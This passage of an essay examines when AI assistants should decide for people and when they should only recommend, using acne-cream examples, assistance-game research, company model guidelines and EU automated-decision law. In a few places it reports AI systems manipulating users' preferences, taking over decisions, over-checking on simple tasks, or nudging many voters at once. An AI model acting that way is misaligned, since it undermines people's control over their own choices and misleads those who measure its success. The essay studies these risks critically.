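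Serving several people creates a further problem, because some of them may gain by misleading the assistant. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which people first choose among options for themselves. The assistant watches, then picks whatever gives the group the highest total benefit. Anyone who exaggerates a preference in the first stage gets a worse option there, which makes lying less attractive. A Bangladeshi landowner who wants a private well, however, gives up nothing by promising to share it.

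Assistance games handle the match effect well because the assistant can earn more reward by learning what each person wants. But once the acne app has learned that the patient wants cream B, letting her choose adds nothing to its reward. Designers could make the shared reward depend on who chooses as well as on the outcome, but they would have to know that who chooses matters and roughly how much.

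### Standards that people could agree on

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistant in such a game is uncertain which utility function a person has but assumes she has one. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it can rank any two. A patient choosing between a treatment that would lengthen her life and one that would make it more comfortable may have no such ranking. This differs from indifference, because a slightly milder version of one treatment would settle the choice for an indifferent patient but may leave a patient who finds the two hard to compare still undecided.

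Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how they would trade quality against cost. For an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life, they would replace the goal of satisfying preferences with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It also lets her values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to help her harm others.

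Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something similar. The people who rate a chatbot's replies during training usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, rather than saying what they would want for themselves.

When an AI system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate its standards. Most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, for example, but the negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. Adding up everyone's preferences would require a common scale for comparing them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people will ever agree on one. They also think no developer that could realistically build an impartial planner for all of humanity has an incentive to do so.

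On this view, what people want is evidence about their values, so the assistant can still provide much of the match effect. People keep their hard choices as a matter of principle, which preserves the choosing effect without anyone measuring it. But where real negotiation is too slow or costly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that people would hypothetically agree on. An optimizer that works out those standards is still deciding for the group, and it may lose some of the cooperation that a real vote can bring.

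### Increasing what people can do

An assistant might also help people without knowing their goals. *AvE* (2020) proposes training it to increase a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens. In the simplest case, each of n actions reliably leads to a different outcome, and empowerment is log₂ n bits. A patient who can pick any of eight acne creams has 3 bits. If the app cuts the list to three, she has about 1.6 bits, and if it prescribes the same cream whatever she does, she has none.

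*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) tests a version of this in the cooking game Overcooked and in a grid with obstacles. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming. The assistant writes code only while its cumulative probability under a language model stays above a cutoff. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running products are 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19. With a cutoff of 0.5, the assistant writes the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer, so she doesn't have to write the routine code but still makes the design decisions.

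Of the three proposals, this one protects the choosing effect most directly, and people can get the match effect for themselves by picking what they want. But the simple measure counts options regardless of quality, so eight poor creams score higher than three good ones. It also doesn't account for the strain of choosing. And a predictable choice can still be important. For example, a surgeon should ask for a patient's consent even if nearly everyone with her condition agrees to surgery.

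### What the training signal leaves out

Many systems learn from predicted results or from what users approve of at the time, and neither signal captures the choosing effect. Suppose an app predicts results from the patient and the cream alone. If a patient wants cream B, the app predicts a score of 54 whether it prescribes B or lets her pick it, but the true score is 55 if she picks it. Since the two predictions are equal, the app will probably prescribe B itself, which saves her a step.

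Approval has a different weakness, because people give it before acting on the plan. A user may rate a workout plan highly because it is clear and detailed, then abandon it in the second week. The goals GPT-5.2 wrote are an example of how much a plan's apparent quality can differ from what people do with it.

Developers could fix this by recording who made each decision and following the results for longer. An acne app could run a doubly randomized preference trial with its patients and compare their skin after three months. A company with a million users could detect a much smaller effect of choosing than the 200-patient PTSD trial could.

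### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should treat users' decisions. Anthropic released its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic uses the constitution in training, though Claude's behavior may not always match it.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, says Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life. If she asks Claude to fix a bug in a way it thinks is unwise, Claude can object but should then try to fix it her way. If she plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is hers. This position is closer to Mill's and Sen's reasons for respecting choice than to a prediction that people get better results when they choose for themselves.

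Claude should also care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it. But if she has said she wants to improve her skills, writing it for her might not be in her interest. To detect manipulation, Askell and Carlsmith suggest asking whether Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was trying to influence her, or whether she would be upset to find out.

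OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Spec's five core values is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The update also adds default behaviors meant to support agency.

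In March 2026 OpenAI explained why it doesn't want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. OpenAI prefers models to follow instructions within set limits, partly because it values people's autonomy.

Both companies therefore want the model to inform and advise people but leave personal decisions to them. Conflicts are harder to settle, such as when a user asks the model to make a decision that she would later wish she had made herself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new Spec's philosophy is much like the old one's, and complains that many of its new examples give little guidance in difficult cases because their answers are obvious. Training may not settle these conflicts either, since one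 of Anthropic's preference models did little to discourage Claude from taking over decisions.

### The law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions, for example when a contract makes the automated decision necessary or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

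These safeguards give the applicant a voice but not decision control. The article is mainly about involving a human, who can be a loan officer. The officer may catch the machine's errors, which improves q, but the applicant gains no control. Likewise, the physicians who review acne prescriptions in Utah may catch errors without giving patients more control.

Calling a machine's output a recommendation doesn't always avoid the EU's general ban on significant decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Like a manager who signs whatever the software proposes, such a lender formally makes the decision, but the score largely determines it.

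In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would weaken Article 22 so that it was no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member governments seem to have resisted. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a February 2026 draft of the Council of the EU's first compromise text dropped the change. In April the Council was still revising its position on data protection, and any amendment also needs the European Parliament's agreement.

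### Recommending instead of deciding

The patient in the earlier example prefers a cream with a quality of 50, and has a match effect of 4 and a choosing effect of 1. The app's choice has a quality of 56. If the app prescribes it without explanation, she scores 56. If the app recommends it and she comes to prefer it, she scores 56 + 4 + 1 = 61. If she refuses it and picks her own, she scores 50 + 4 + 1 = 55.

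Let p be the share of patients who come to prefer the recommended cream. The average result of recommending is

61p + 55(1 − p) = 55 + 6p,

which is more than 56 once p is above one in six. Persuasion brings a gain of 5 points and refusal costs only 1, so the app can afford many refusals. More generally, if g is the gap in quality between the two creams, recommending does better when

p > 1 − (m + c)/g.

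If the gap is smaller than m + c, recommending does better even if it persuades nobody.

Some patients will accept the cream without coming to prefer it, perhaps because refusing takes effort. If they score 56, the same as under an imposed choice, they don't affect the comparison. Recommending then does better if more than one patient is persuaded for every five who refuse.

Recommending also has an advantage that doesn't show up in the average match effect. Suppose the match effect is 1 for half the patients and 7 for the other half. Patients with a mild preference would score 52 with their own cream, so they do better accepting the app's, which scores 56. Those with a strong preference should refuse it, because they would score 58 with their own. If all patients choose the cream that works better for them, the average is 57, a point higher than if the app imposed its cream, even though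 the app hasn't changed anyone's preference. To get the same result by choosing for patients, the app would have to know how strongly each one felt.

An optimizer that explains its choice before imposing it is harder for a recommendation to beat. Patients persuaded by the explanation score 60, because they get the match effect but not the choosing effect, and the others score 56. If p is the share persuaded, the average is 56 + 4p, so recommending does better only if it persuades more than half of patients. The table shows the share a recommendation has to persuade to do better, assuming that explanations work equally well in both arrangements.

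| Quality gap | To beat an unexplained decision | To beat an explained decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | None | None |
| 6 points | 17% | 50% |
| 10 points | 50% | 83% |
| 20 points | 75% | 94% |

The case for recommending is therefore weaker than the one-in-six figure suggests, unless holding the decision also has value in itself.

It is uncertain how many people an AI would persuade. Most people in the British trial said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but people can follow advice without coming to want what it recommends. Many will also compromise, as the South Korean employees did, and the compromise may be better or worse than either original plan.

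### When recommending does worse

Considering a recommendation takes some attention. If this lowers the patient's score by 3 points, the app has to persuade two-thirds of patients, instead of one-sixth, to do better than an unexplained decision. If it lowers the score by 5 points, recommending can't do better even if every patient agrees.

Trivial decisions often fail this test because the interruption outweighs the small possible gain. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a train doesn't want to be asked which file format the receipt should be in. Askell and Carlsmith list checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the ways Claude can be unhelpful. In an emergency, the delay from asking also makes the outcome worse. For example, if a car only recommended braking, the driver would often brake too late.

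A very large quality gap can also make deciding for people better than recommending. With a gap of 40 points, recommending has to persuade more than 87% of people to produce better outcomes, even if the alternative is an unexplained decision. If AI systems become much better than people at predicting which treatments work, more decisions could have gaps this large. Some philosophers would still object to forcing a treatment on a competent adult, but they couldn't argue that she would get a better result by choosing.

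The calculation also assumes that a persuaded patient has good reasons for changing her mind. Suppose a chatbot talks her into a cream with a quality of 47. She now prefers it and picks it herself, so she scores 52. She would have scored 55 if the chatbot had left her alone. A company that tracked only acceptance would count this as a success.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system trained to satisfy people's current preferences may learn to shift those preferences, and that nobody has a clear test for which shifts are legitimate. Some checks are still possible. An app that helps patients choose a cream could record what they want before and after its advice, then check whether those who changed their minds got better results. It could also show some patients the best case for another cream. If their preference disappears once they hear it, that preference probably reflects how the app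 presented the options more than what they value.

### Matching the arrangement to the decision

These conditions suggest that AI systems should decide more for people in some cases than in others. The table gives starting points, which a person could change by asking for more or less control.

| Decision | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to invest a pension | Default with opt-out | Mostly technical, and the fund needs no effort from the saver |
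| Which antidepressant to take | The AI predicts the effects, and patient and doctor choose | Patients weigh side effects differently |
| An exercise goal | The AI drafts several, and the person picks and edits | Nothing happens unless the person acts |
| Whether to have major surgery | Recommendation, with time to reconsider | Silence could lead to something permanent |
| Where to put a shared well | Engineers or an AI rule out unsafe sites, and residents decide among the rest | Neighbors have to share and maintain it |
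| How to sort an inbox | The AI decides, with an undo button | Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse |

When a decision can't be reversed, an error does more harm, which strengthens the case for letting the better judge decide. But the person also can't correct the optimizer later, so an opt-out that she overlooks doesn't protect her. Requiring her clear agreement makes sense here even when the AI is the better judge. A patient or parent who finds the choice unbearable can still ask the doctor to make it.

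If an option, such as an exercise plan or psychotherapy, requires months of effort from the person, the AI should at least find out what they are willing to do, even if it then makes the choice.

A vote is most useful when the members have to follow the rule or pay for repairs. It is less useful when a city with a million residents chooses a brand of water pump. People can also divide a decision that has both technical and non-technical parts, as the Bangladesh program did.

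### Doubts about leaving people the final say

The PTSD trial found little sign of c, so a critic could argue that c is too small to justify all this. On that view, an AI that asked people what they wanted and then assigned it would do about as well as one that let them choose. That may be right for many medical decisions if only results count. But the AI still needs accurate answers, and the easiest way to find out whether an answer was wrong is to let the person refuse the assignment.

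Recommending may also help some people more than others. A confident, well-informed patient can question an AI's advice and reject it for good reasons, while someone with less education may refuse a good treatment because she misunderstood it. Automatic enrollment made retirement saving less unequal partly because people didn't have to sign up. This is a serious objection to only recommending where the people who decline help are often those who need it most. A default with a simple opt-out would partly address it, at least for reversible decisions.

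An AI's recommendation may leave people little real control. People who approve whatever the AI proposes, to avoid the effort of checking, then take the blame for decisions they barely made. Offering two or three real alternatives would help, and so would asking people what matters to them before they see the recommendation. Neither measure prevents the problem if the AI also writes the descriptions of the options.

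### Many small delegations

Delegations that each look harmless may add up to a large loss, and this is the hardest objection to answer with current evidence. Suppose a woman hands an AI 1,000 minor decisions. Each turns out half a point better than if she had made it herself, but each time she also loses some practice, which makes all her own later decisions 0.01 points worse. The delegations gain her 500 points in total, but by the end every decision she makes herself is 10 points worse, so after 100 of those she has lost 1,000. Researchers who studied any single delegation would find a gain of half a point and no detectable harm.

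Losses can also add up across people. Askell and Carlsmith point out that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. If a million people ask a chatbot about a local election and it changes the votes of one in a hundred, 10,000 votes shift in the same direction. A human adviser who influenced 50 clients at the same rate would probably not change any votes.

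The numbers for lost practice are invented, and the true loss could be zero. People have long relied on doctors and encyclopedias without obvious harm, and Askell and Carlsmith think relying on AI can be just as healthy if people's trust depends on how reliable the AI is. Delegating dull decisions may also leave more attention for important ones, as good defaults did in a laboratory experiment. The school studies are a reason to take the worry seriously, but they were too short to show what happens after years of use.

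To test the objection, researchers would have to randomize people instead of single decisions. For a year, they could have an AI manage the household budgets of one group and only advise another, then take the AI away from both groups and see how well each managed alone. This design would miss effects on people who never used the AI but live among many who do, so some trials would have to randomize whole schools or towns.
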